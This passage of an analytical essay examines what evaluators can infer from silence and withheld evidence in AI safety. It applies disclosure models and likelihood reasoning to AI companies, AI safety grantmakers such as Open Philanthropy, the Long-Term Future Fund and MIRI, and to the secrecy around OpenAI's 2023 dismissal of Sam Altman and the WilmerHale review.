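Smith points out that the same mathematics applies to a manager who has information but can't credibly convey it. For AI safety, q is therefore best understood as the chance that a company has the evidence and is free to release it. A confidentiality contract that applies whatever the evidence shows lowers q. This makes silence less suspicious, even when it comes from companies that have no such contract and prefer to say nothing.

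Casper and colleagues propose that governments first require companies to produce and document evidence, and the model provides another reason to do so. If such a rule raised q from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of companies whose quality became public would rise from 29% to 68%, even without a requirement to publish. Compulsory registration of drug trials may have worked partly this way, since a company can't pretend that a registered trial never took place.

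Smith cites research finding that managers forecast poor earnings more often than these models can explain, and suggests that managers want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they delay. *No news is good news* models the second motive: concealing bad news is risky because outsiders may reveal it and trigger costly litigation. Where that threat is strong enough, silence can be reassuring. Guttman, Kremer and a colleague at Tel Aviv University (2024) add a news source that may be accurate or fake. In their model, managers with evidence always publish results above an upper threshold, never publish those below a lower one, and publish results in between only some of the time. One company could therefore publish a middling result while another with the same result stays silent, and an evaluator would be wrong to infer that the silent one had done worse.

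### Are readers suspicious enough?

All these models assume that readers draw the correct conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with an experimental game. Senders had private information and chose whether to disclose it to receivers, who then acted on what they had or hadn't seen. The researchers also asked senders what they believed receivers would do, and receivers what they believed senders were hiding.

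Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling stopped partway. They had good reason to withhold, because many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence and senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average.

Readers who trust silent companies too much reward concealment. Suppose that companies' results are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1 and every company has evidence it can publish for free, but readers rate silent companies at 0.3. All companies below 0.3 will then stay silent. Their true average is 0.15, so readers overrate them by 0.15 on average, and a company with the worst possible result gains 0.3 by saying nothing.

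Jin and colleagues found that players were too trusting of silence when they didn't get repeated feedback. The public seldom gets such feedback about AI companies, because a withheld test result usually stays withheld. Doctors who read about antidepressants were in much the same position until researchers compared the journals with the FDA's files. Relying on public suspicion to make companies disclose their results would therefore be unwise, though the experiment doesn't measure how suspicious professional evaluators are.

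### When nobody has reported a problem

An evaluator is usually reassured when a company's critics are silent, even though the company's own silence is usually a reason for suspicion. If no journalist, former employee or outside tester has alleged that the company skipped its safety tests, the evaluator may conclude that it ran them.

Historians call this kind of inference an argument from silence. Its strength depends on whether a writer would have known about an event and would have mentioned it. Marco Polo's account of China doesn't mention the Great Wall, which some sceptics have taken as a sign that he never went there. The omission is much less surprising given that the Ming emperors built most of the wall that tourists visit today, and their dynasty began decades after Polo's death.

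The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analyses the modern version in a chapter called *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He uses "coverage" as a general term for what justifies the inference. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists his five conditions. Someone must be in a position to report on the subject, they must be reliable at finding and reporting the relevant facts, and they must have had enough time to do so. There must have been no report, and the person drawing the inference must be someone who would have noticed one.

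These conditions hold for the claim that a leading AI company has dismissed its chief executive. Many reporters cover such companies, and a dismissal is hard to hide, so the news would spread within hours. The conditions don't hold for the claim that an internal test went badly, because reporters may have no way to learn about the test and the few people who know may be unable to talk. An evaluator can therefore reasonably say "I would have heard" about a dismissal but not about a bad test result, even at the same company.

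In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes a friend who confidently denied that extreme poverty had fallen greatly over the previous two decades, saying he would have heard about it. The fall had happened but received relatively little coverage. By contrast, a sports fan who has seen no news of a star player's transfer can reasonably conclude that the player is still with the team.

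Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, uses Goldberg's idea to defend trust in scientific experts, but says the idea doesn't extend to minor details or obscure subjects. Levy wouldn't expect to hear about a small revision to estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, or a new date for a Bronze Age volcanic eruption. Most AI safety grants are probably also too obscure for the idea to apply. If a small research project fails, no newspaper will report it, so the absence of bad news about a funder's grants is very weak evidence that they succeeded.

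Levy also points out that people can be wrong about whether they have coverage. Someone with unreliable informants may feel as well informed as someone with excellent ones. An evaluator therefore can't judge coverage by how familiar the field seems, and has to check who could have learned of a problem and whether they were free to report it.

### How much should silence change a belief?

If seeing some evidence would make a hypothesis more probable, not seeing it must make the hypothesis at least slightly less probable. This is because the probability beforehand is a weighted average of the probabilities after each of the two possible results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, makes this argument in a reply, quoted by Econlib, to the saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. The effect may be tiny. Fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record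 is only weak evidence that a species never existed.

The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed the fossil case in a 2009 paper by comparing likelihoods, which are the probabilities that competing hypotheses give to the same observation. Applied to missing evidence about AI safety, the rule is that silence supports a hypothesis only in so far as silence is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In terms of odds:

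odds of a problem after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if there is a problem / chance of silence if there isn't)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company's model has a serious safety problem. The company won't discuss its test results. The evaluator judges that a company with a serious problem would stay silent 70% of the time and a company without one 50% of the time. Silence therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, which raises the probability from 20% to 26%. If a gag makes silence 95% likely in either case, the probability stays at 20%.

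The probability rises only to 26% because half of the companies without a problem also stay silent. Even if every company with a serious problem kept quiet, silence would only double the odds, raising the probability to 33%. An evaluator can get strong evidence from silence only by asking a question that nearly every company without a problem would answer.

Silence from critics, unlike silence from the company, is evidence against a serious problem. Suppose there is a 40% chance that nobody will make a public allegation if the company has a serious problem, and a 95% chance if it doesn't. The absence of allegations then lowers the probability of a serious problem from 20% to about 10%. But if contracts prevent most former employees from speaking, the 40% chance might rise to 90%, and the probability of a problem would fall only to about 19%. Limits on disclosure therefore make silence weaker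 evidence, whether it comes from the company or its critics.

An evaluator also has to ask whether several silences have the same cause. Three independent refusals to answer, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, would raise the probability from 20% to 41%. If one instruction from the legal department explains all three, the second and third refusals add no evidence, and the probability rises only to 26%.

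A gag can itself be evidence of a serious problem if the company chose it. If companies with serious problems are twice as likely as others to demand a gag, then learning of one should raise the probability that the company has such a problem from 20% to 33%. The silence that follows adds no further evidence. The gag doesn't raise the probability if the company imposed it on all its staff years before the problem could have arisen.

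### Silence and legitimate duties

Reading anything into silence punishes people who have a duty to keep quiet, such as lawyers protecting their clients' secrets and outside testers bound by contracts. In Dye's model, when 90% of companies are able to publish evidence, the other 10% have an average quality of 0.5, but readers rate them at 0.24. Readers give the same rating to companies that are hiding bad evidence, whose average quality is only 0.12. The rating is correct for silent companies as a whole, but it gives those hiding bad evidence credit that belongs to those unable to publish. It also gives people a reason to clear their names by breaking a promise or publishing dangerous details.

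One response is to separate belief from punishment. In American criminal trials, jurors must not treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt, although a sensible observer might sometimes find it suspicious. An evaluator who thinks there is a 26% chance of a serious problem has reason to ask more questions, but publishing a verdict against the company on that basis would be unfair.

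Evaluators can also learn more from silence if they know which companies really have a duty of confidentiality. Suppose that a confidentiality rule silences half of all companies whatever they have found, and that the other half stay silent 70% of the time if they have a serious problem and 50% of the time if they don't. An evaluator who can't tell the two halves apart will see silence from 85% of companies with a problem and 75% of those without one, and should raise the estimated chance of a problem at a silent company from 20% to 22%. If a trustworthy third party confirms which companies the rule covers, the estimate goes back to 20% for those companies and rises to 26% for silent companies that the rule doesn't cover. The confirmation protects companies with a genuine duty and makes the silence of the rest more informative. It has to come from someone other than the company, because a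 company with bad news has an incentive to claim a duty falsely.

Silence can be informative even when nobody has done anything wrong, because some legitimate duties to withhold information depend on the result. If developers follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice on when to leave a model's name out of a public report, an unnamed model is more likely than a named one to have a dangerous weakness. The omission is then evidence that the model is dangerous, but not that the developer has behaved badly.

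## What can outsiders learn about whether AI safety grants worked?

Charities that fund AI safety have fewer commercial secrets than the companies that build AI, and some started out committed to openness. They still leave gaps in the public record. How much the gaps matter depends on whether an evaluator wants to know why a funder made a grant or what came of it.

### Open Philanthropy stops explaining every grant

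Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. It grew out of GiveWell, which recommends charities and tries to publish its full reasoning so that donors can check it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both, wrote in 2007 that foundations were staggeringly arrogant to keep their reasoning confidential. Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant.

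Explaining grants to the public had become time-consuming. The case for a grant now often rested on staff expertise and long conversations with specialists, which are hard to convey to outsiders. Karnofsky spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk deserved charitable money, and they still gave only a broad outline. Program officers had once written a single document as both the internal record and the public explanation. By 2016 other staff wrote the public version separately, so writing it no longer helped the funder keep track of its own thinking.

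Karnofsky also saw less benefit in publishing, because general readers who couldn't see the full case rarely sent useful criticism, and most of the useful criticism came from specialists. When he made the same point in a later essay, readers replied that Open Philanthropy's research notes had saved them months of work. A funder that counts only the criticism it receives will overlook that benefit, as well as the value of its write-ups to anyone who later wants to judge its grants.

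Karnofsky also worried that write-ups could cause harm. Political opponents could use them to anticipate a grantee's plans, some critics might harass staff, and readers might misunderstand the funder's thinking, which could damage its reputation. On AI, he worried about seeming alarmist to some people and obsessed with technology to others. US classification rules don't allow secrecy to protect a reputation, though Karnofsky's stated fear was misinterpretation, not exposure.

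Under the new policy, Open Philanthropy would still write about grants that were especially representative or interesting. For most of the others it would publish the date, amount and recipient. If even those facts were sensitive, it would generally hold them back "until and unless" it had a good strategy for communicating about the grant. Karnofsky expected this to be rare. The rule has no deadline, so a delay can become permanent. Outsiders also can't tell how many grants it covers.

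When a funder writes up a grant at the time it is made, it records its reasons before anyone knows the result. Open Philanthropy therefore couldn't choose which grants to explain based on how they turned out, so having fewer write-ups doesn't by itself inflate its apparent success rate. It does make it harder to judge whether a grant was a wise decision. Without the original reasoning, an evaluator has to rely on what staff remember expecting, and they may remember it differently once they know what happened.

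The funder has since reduced its disclosures further. In 2023 it stopped naming most individual grantees and removed some names from old pages, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*. This protects people's privacy, but an evaluator can't look up what an unnamed researcher went on to publish. In mid-2025 the funder also stopped its practice of writing a short summary page for most grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Its databases still list the "vast majority" of grants, usually within a few months, with rare exceptions for safety, privacy and work that publicity would make much less effective. Outsiders can therefore get a nearly full count of the grants, although some entries combine several. But they can learn little about what the funder hoped to achieve with a typical recent grant.

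### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy published its reasoning for what is probably its most disputed AI grant. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, particularly the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the work the money would fund. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Outsiders therefore have unusually good evidence about this decision, including evidence that a critic would want.

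Outsiders have much less evidence about the results. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more in-depth review at the end of the three years, before any renewal. It planned to ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one. The write-up's passage about the reviews didn't promise to publish them, and Open Philanthropy appears never to have published any.

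The lack of a further grant to OpenAI in the grants database is weak evidence that the review went badly, although some readers drew that conclusion. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and could then raise far larger sums from investors, so Open Philanthropy would probably have let the grant lapse whatever it thought of the results. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor.

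Before the board crisis of 2023, Karnofsky discussed the grant with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare, but he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He thought it had set some important precedents and probably cared more about AI risk than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also thought the grant should be judged separately, since much of its purpose was to gain a part in OpenAI's early decisions. He said this had brought benefits but gave no example of a decision that his presence had changed. The sentence in which he ranked the grant against others is garbled in the published transcript, so it can't be safely quoted.

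When asked on a forum what the board seat had achieved, Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy helps to give away, said he wasn't sure what he could share "for legal reasons." He said in general terms that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. According to one second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy employee has said that the seat led to positive changes that a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing. An evaluator can't give these statements much weight, because people close to the grant would be likely to make them whether the seat had mattered a great deal or only a little.

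A director exerts influence mostly through conversations that colleagues expect to stay private. If this influence works, the company may delay a product or run a test it would have skipped, but outsiders cannot see what it would otherwise have decided. As Moskovitz pointed out, it is hard to establish what any one board member changed. Critics allege that the grant helped OpenAI speed up the race to build powerful AI, and everyone can see OpenAI's products and the billions that competitors have spent in response. The public record therefore makes the grant look worse than it would if both effects were equally visible.

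Critics can see OpenAI's growth, but not how much of it Open Philanthropy's grant caused. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total expenses of roughly $32 million. If Open Philanthropy paid the grant in equal instalments of $10 million a year, it would have covered nearly a third of that total. But OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, and some might have given more without the grant.

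Moskovitz reviewed some communications from the time and talked to Karnofsky. He concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money, and created its for-profit arm, sooner than it did. He gave effectively no weight to the possibility that OpenAI would never have started. One reply was that few of the grant's critics assume OpenAI would never have started, and that they instead think it might have had to accept worse terms from investors, which could have slowed it down. Moskovitz has an obvious interest in the answer, and outsiders can't read the communications he consulted. Even if they could, they would have to guess what investors would have offered.

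A single board minute showing that Karnofsky had persuaded OpenAI to adopt an important safety measure might reverse the verdict that the grant was a mistake. Such a minute could easily exist without outsiders knowing, so the public record doesn't justify much confidence that his board seat achieved something or that it achieved nothing. Critics add that the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 suggests that any influence didn't last.

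### Following up 28 small grants

Evaluators can learn more from a large group of grants. The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations and makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals working on AI safety. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the researcher Nuño Sempere looked at what had come of the grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then, all the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

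Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google and on two websites where people discuss AI safety, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He consulted few other people and aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He rated 23 grants and left out another five, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
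|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to rate | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

Sempere published his reasoning for only two of the ratings. One grant gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Miles's videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant as more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. The other grant gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. Sempere found it difficult to evaluate because he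 wasn't Russian, so he relied on the organiser's account that the money had kept the centre open until it could support itself, and rated the grant as successful as expected. Both ratings measure activity more than any effect on the risks from AI, so even the visible successes are uncertain.

A private version of the review goes through the grants one by one. Sempere showed it to some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful, but he decided against publishing it. He thought that most of the grantees had taken reasonable risks, that being publicly rated a failure could hurt them, and that some of his ratings might be wrong. These are decent reasons, but without the private version, an outsider who wants to check the other 21 ratings has to evaluate those grants from scratch.

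Many of the grantees had little presence on the internet, which Sempere was at first inclined to treat as a sign of failure. When he followed up some of the grants, he found that several of these grantees had apparently produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. He doesn't say how many grantees this applied to or how good the work was, but his findings confirm that not having heard of any results is a poor guide to whether a small research grant produced them.

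Of the 17 grants with enough information for a rating, 11 (65%) met or beat expectations. Counting every unrated grant as a failure gives a lower bound on the share of all grants that did so, and counting every one as a success gives an upper bound.

| Grants included | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 that Sempere assessed | 48% | 74% |
| All 28 | 39% | 79% |
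| The 23, weighted by money | 41% | 76% |
| All 28, weighted by money | 33% | 81% |

The ranges are wider when grants are weighted by dollar amount because the six grants with little information were larger on average. They averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the 17 that Sempere could rate.

Sempere left out five grants because of his own connections, which may have little to do with how the projects went, although well-connected people may do better than average. The six grants with little information are more worrying, because failed projects usually leave fewer traces than successful ones. If that holds here, those six succeeded no more often than the grants with more information, and the range for the 23 narrows to between 48% and 65%.

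By Sempere's ratings, more than half of the 23 grants probably met expectations. Only one of the six grants with silent grantees would need to have done so, and some silent grantees turned out to have produced work. For more than half of all 28 grants to have met expectations, at least four of the 11 missing ones would need to have done so. Sempere wrote of a "30 to 40% success rate," which part of him found disappointing. He doesn't explain the figure, and it is lower than the 48% his table gives even if all six grants with silent grantees failed.

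He added that a low success rate might be right for hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. In Patel's interview, Karnofsky describes his job this way, as finding ten projects of which nine "fail embarrassingly" and the tenth makes up for them. A success rate isn't much use for judging such a funder. The evaluator needs the average value of the grants, and can't calculate an upper limit on it while some results are missing, because one hidden project could in principle be worth more than all the visible ones together. In practice, outsiders would probably hear about a success that large, unless the grantee wanted to keep it secret.

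### The fund's own reports

The fund's managers have sometimes published figures that help evaluators. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 grantees, with grants worth $1.41 million, had asked them not to include public reports. If these are all among the 327, the fund left out 16% of its grants by number and 12% by money. The upper and lower bounds on its success rate would then be at least 16 percentage points apart, because the omitted grants could all have succeeded or all have failed. Outsiders can calculate this gap only because the fund published the number of omitted grants.

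Grantees who ask for privacy when they apply don't yet know their results, so their requests should bias the success rate less than hiding failures would. The requests may still skew the mix of projects that outsiders see. One of the fund's managers later wrote that it had made relatively few advocacy grants and that the notable ones were, unfortunately, private. Outsiders who judged the fund's advocacy work by its public grants would miss those notable ones.

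For some of the public grants, the 2023 report assesses the decision separately from its outcome. Linchuan Zhang had recommended paying $71,000 for advice on how the US could better regulate prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Zhang was "still a bit confused" about how happy to be with the result but continued to think it a good grant given what was known at the time. The report also includes Zhang's March 2022 notes on a $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold, a prediction-market website, and a June 2023 update. By then the team had performed at or moderately above expectations, but money for such projects had become much scarcer, so Zhang was less sure the grant had been worth its cost.

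Dated notes like these let a reader compare what a grantmaker expected with what happened. According to the report, however, only the first of several earlier grants to the AI researcher Alexander Turner had a public write-up. EA Funds, which runs the fund, has a database that gives a project summary, recipient and amount for every public grant. When it launched the database, EA Funds called the earlier reports on managers' reasoning "excellent" but time-consuming.

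Even a grantmaker who writes everything down may have little direct evidence to share. Oliver Habryka recommended $100,000 for the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's theoretical work on AI alignment, though he had engaged with relatively little of it because it was so technical. He relied on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions, and warned readers not to put much trust in his predictions about the work's effects. The grant covered half of Kosoy's stipend, and the other half came from an organisation whose own results are much harder to see.

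### MIRI's secret research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that for many years worked mainly on the theory of how to make smarter-than-human AI systems safe. In its *2018 Update*, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default." Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

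Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons. The most distinctive was that a theory of how to make AI safe might also show people how to make it more powerful, and nobody could tell in advance whether it would. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit, which makes errors easier to control but doesn't make computers faster. Researchers drew on probability theory to develop software that recognises cats in photographs, though the theory can't do this by itself. Soares argued that MIRI should spread its ideas widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but that publishing them could do harm if they were like probability theory.

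Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely when everyone present knew the ideas would stay private. Otherwise they tended to avoid any thought that might be dangerous to publish. Writing for outsiders also took time away from research, and he thought it had little benefit while the ideas were still half-formed.

MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to recruit staff, get feedback and raise money, since prospective donors would have more trouble judging whether the work was worth supporting. It expected to face most of these difficulties in full.

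Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed." He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether his team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, though he and others still had some hope for the theory. MIRI (2024) repeated this assessment and said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

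Outsiders have good reason to believe this admission, because an organisation that lives on donations gains nothing obvious by exaggerating its failures. But they can't tell from it whether the approach is worth trying again. Someone else should perhaps try it if the team worked badly, but not if the theory was wrong. A published account of the research would let other specialists form a view, but MIRI left out the technical details and said only that it had been looking for new foundations for AI systems, as an alternative to the standard methods of machine learning.

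Outsiders can't reliably judge MIRI's research by what it published, either. The 2020 update describes several pieces of public work, including a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents, but calls this work "unrepresentative of our research as a whole." MIRI's claims of success were also hard to check. In 2018, Soares said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually" on a result he had already reported, a solution to the original version of a problem about how an AI system could reason about its successors.

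The secrecy also makes it harder to judge MIRI's funders. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, more than two-thirds of the support MIRI listed for the year. Open Philanthropy's staff may have known much more about the research than the public did, since Karnofsky's 2016 policy allows for sharing information confidentially with trusted parties. Other funders and grantees can do the same. The staff may have seen promising early results, in which case continuing to fund the work could have been sensible even though it failed, or they may have seen nothing and relied on the researchers' reputation. The public record doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

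### Reviewers who saw private files

Donors can also ask someone else to look at a funder's files. In 2023 Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, began evaluating the funds it recommends. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) assessed the Emerging Challenges Fund, which the advisory firm Longview Philanthropy runs for donors who want to reduce the risk of global catastrophes.

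Longview gave the reviewers almost all of its reasoning for several of the fund's grants. For the rest, they saw what Longview had told donors, which usually left out some considerations that staff had weighed. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations, along with internal documents on how it chooses grants. They concluded that the process was solid and generally worked as intended. Giving What We Can recommended both the fund and the Long-Term Future Fund because it found no clear reason to prefer either for a donor's next dollar.

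Townsend acknowledges several limits of this work. Longview had anonymised key considerations in some files because they were sensitive. The reviewers spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and discussion, and lacked deep expertise in the subject. They also had a conflict of interest because Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022 and managed its communications until partway through the evaluation. Because the report couldn't include details of individual grants, readers "still have to trust our judgement and reasoning to a significant extent."

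The private files mainly helped the reviewers judge whether Longview chose grants sensibly. But they saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and then turned down, so they had little basis for saying whether it rejected the right projects. They learned less about results, because the fund was too new to have much of a track record and often supported projects that another donor would have paid for anyway. Such a project might succeed without the fund having made any difference.

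Reviews of grant results are still scarce. When a critic complained that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees seemed to have produced almost nothing, one of its managers agreed that the fund should publish more retrospective evaluations, but wrote that it was unhappy with the ones it had commissioned. The manager also offered to check the critic's list against the progress reports that grantees send to the fund in private. That comparison would show, for a few grants, how often a project that looks like a failure from outside really was one, much as the FDA's files let researchers check the public record on antidepressants.

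## How did the account of OpenAI's 2023 board decision change as evidence came out?

A board's dismissal of a chief executive, unlike a grant, has no comparison group, so it has to be judged by what the directors knew and why they acted. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair. Pressure from employees and investors brought Altman back within days, and only one of the four directors kept a seat. Evidence about the directors' reasons came out over the next two and a half years, mostly from people with a stake in how others judged them.

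### One sentence of explanation

The board's announcement, published on the day it dismissed Altman, gave the reason in one sentence (OpenAI, 2023). After a "deliberative review process," the directors had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which made it hard for them to do their job. They didn't say what he had been less than candid about.

They also withheld the fact that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the same announcement named interim chief executive.

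Without a fuller explanation from the board, some outsiders guessed that Ilya Sutskever had seen a frightening technical advance. The journalist Andrew Marantz recalled in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that "What did Ilya see?" remained a popular question in Silicon Valley for years. Others concluded that the directors had no reason worth giving. That helped Altman, who could tell investors that the board had fired him over some "vaporous thing," as Marantz's co-author Ronan Farrow paraphrased it. The board's announcement was consistent with both explanations, and also with Altman having repeatedly misled the board.

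### Why the directors said so little

The directors planned some of the secrecy. Sutskever later testified that he sent his memo only to the three independent directors because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He used self-deleting email because he feared a leak. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that they had told almost nobody except their lawyers because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

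The directors' reasons for staying silent before the vote don't explain why they kept their examples to themselves once Altman was out and employees were demanding an explanation. A March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey reported that they did so partly because they felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence Murati had supplied. The Verge (2026) describes Murati passing screenshots and records of text messages to Sutskever. She was in an awkward position because she was running the company and still in touch with Altman. When he texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026).

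The idea that lawyers told the directors to stay quiet is mostly conjecture, though second-hand accounts to that effect have circulated since the firing. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reports that testimony at a 2026 trial accused the board of following bad legal advice when it dismissed Altman, though experts thought poor governance was a more likely cause. But advice on dismissing an executive is different from advice to say nothing afterwards. Privilege protects what the board's lawyers told it, so outsiders may never be able to check what the advice was.

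### The law firm's review

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings that was a few hundred words long. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and restored his seat.

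Many readers took the review's summary as an acquittal, but it supports much less than that. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) presented it as one, while the article more carefully reported that the review had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing that would have "mandated" firing him.

| Finding in the summary | What it settles | What it leaves open |
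|---|---|---|
| The board "acted within its broad discretion" | The directors had the power to dismiss Altman | Whether they used it wisely |
| Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" | The directors were not obliged to dismiss him | Whether his conduct justified dismissal |
| The November statement "accurately recounted" the board's decision and rationales | The directors gave their real reason | Whether Altman had in fact misled them |
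| The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" | Fear of a dangerous product was not the motive | Whether Altman misinformed colleagues about safety procedures |
| The board acted "without a full inquiry" and without hearing Altman | The process was hasty | What a full inquiry would have found |

WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" means only that the board was not obliged to dismiss him. His conduct could still have given the board good grounds to do so. The finding doesn't establish that he never lied to the board, because boards have wide latitude over whom they employ and few kinds of conduct oblige them to dismiss an executive. Whether lying would have done so depends on the standard WilmerHale applied, which OpenAI didn't publish. The finding that the board had discretion to dismiss Altman doesn't count against him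 either, because a board can lawfully dismiss a chief executive who has done nothing wrong.

The summary also lists subjects that did not prompt the decision, including OpenAI's finances and its statements to "investors, customers, or business partners." The list leaves out statements to the board, which were the subject of the directors' stated complaint.

The new board deserves some credit for publishing the findings that its predecessors had given their real reason for removing Altman and had acted within their powers. Neither finding helped Altman, and the board could have left both out. The criticism of the old board's haste has also held up well. WilmerHale found that the directors gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns and didn't foresee that removing him would destabilise the company.

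### A review without a report

Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) that boards favour law firms for such inquiries because attorney-client privilege then protects any problems the lawyers find. The privilege covers what witnesses tell the firm and what the firm tells the board, but not the events themselves. A court can still make a witness describe what Altman did, though usually not what the witness told WilmerHale about it.

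The privilege belongs to OpenAI, as the client, and OpenAI can give it up. But a company that releases a favourable finding from its lawyers' work and relies on it in court may have to hand over the rest, because judges are wary of letting a party disclose only what helps its case. A cautious board therefore has a reason to publish conclusions and hold back the evidence for them.

WilmerHale never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew's account of a later *New Yorker* investigation. The board received the findings in oral briefings. Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* contrasts this with the reports that followed the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. So there is no report that a court could order OpenAI to produce or an employee could leak. Notes of the interviews may survive, but privilege probably covers them. Otherwise the findings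 survive only in the memories of the lawyers and the few directors they briefed. One of those directors, Summers, left the board in November 2025 after the release of his emails with Jeffrey Epstein, Fortune (2025) reported.

How much the missing report should worry an evaluator depends on when Taylor and Summers decided not to have one, which the public record doesn't show. Its absence reveals almost nothing about what WilmerHale found if they decided at the outset, but is more suspicious if they decided after hearing the findings. De Bretteville said that companies generally gain nothing by publicising an internal investigation, and law firms discourage written reports on computer break-ins for much the same reason. But OpenAI's review was also meant to restore confidence, which gave the company more reason than most to publish a report that vindicated its chief executive. James Park, a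 law professor at UCLA, warned at the time that secrecy could make OpenAI look as if it had something to hide.

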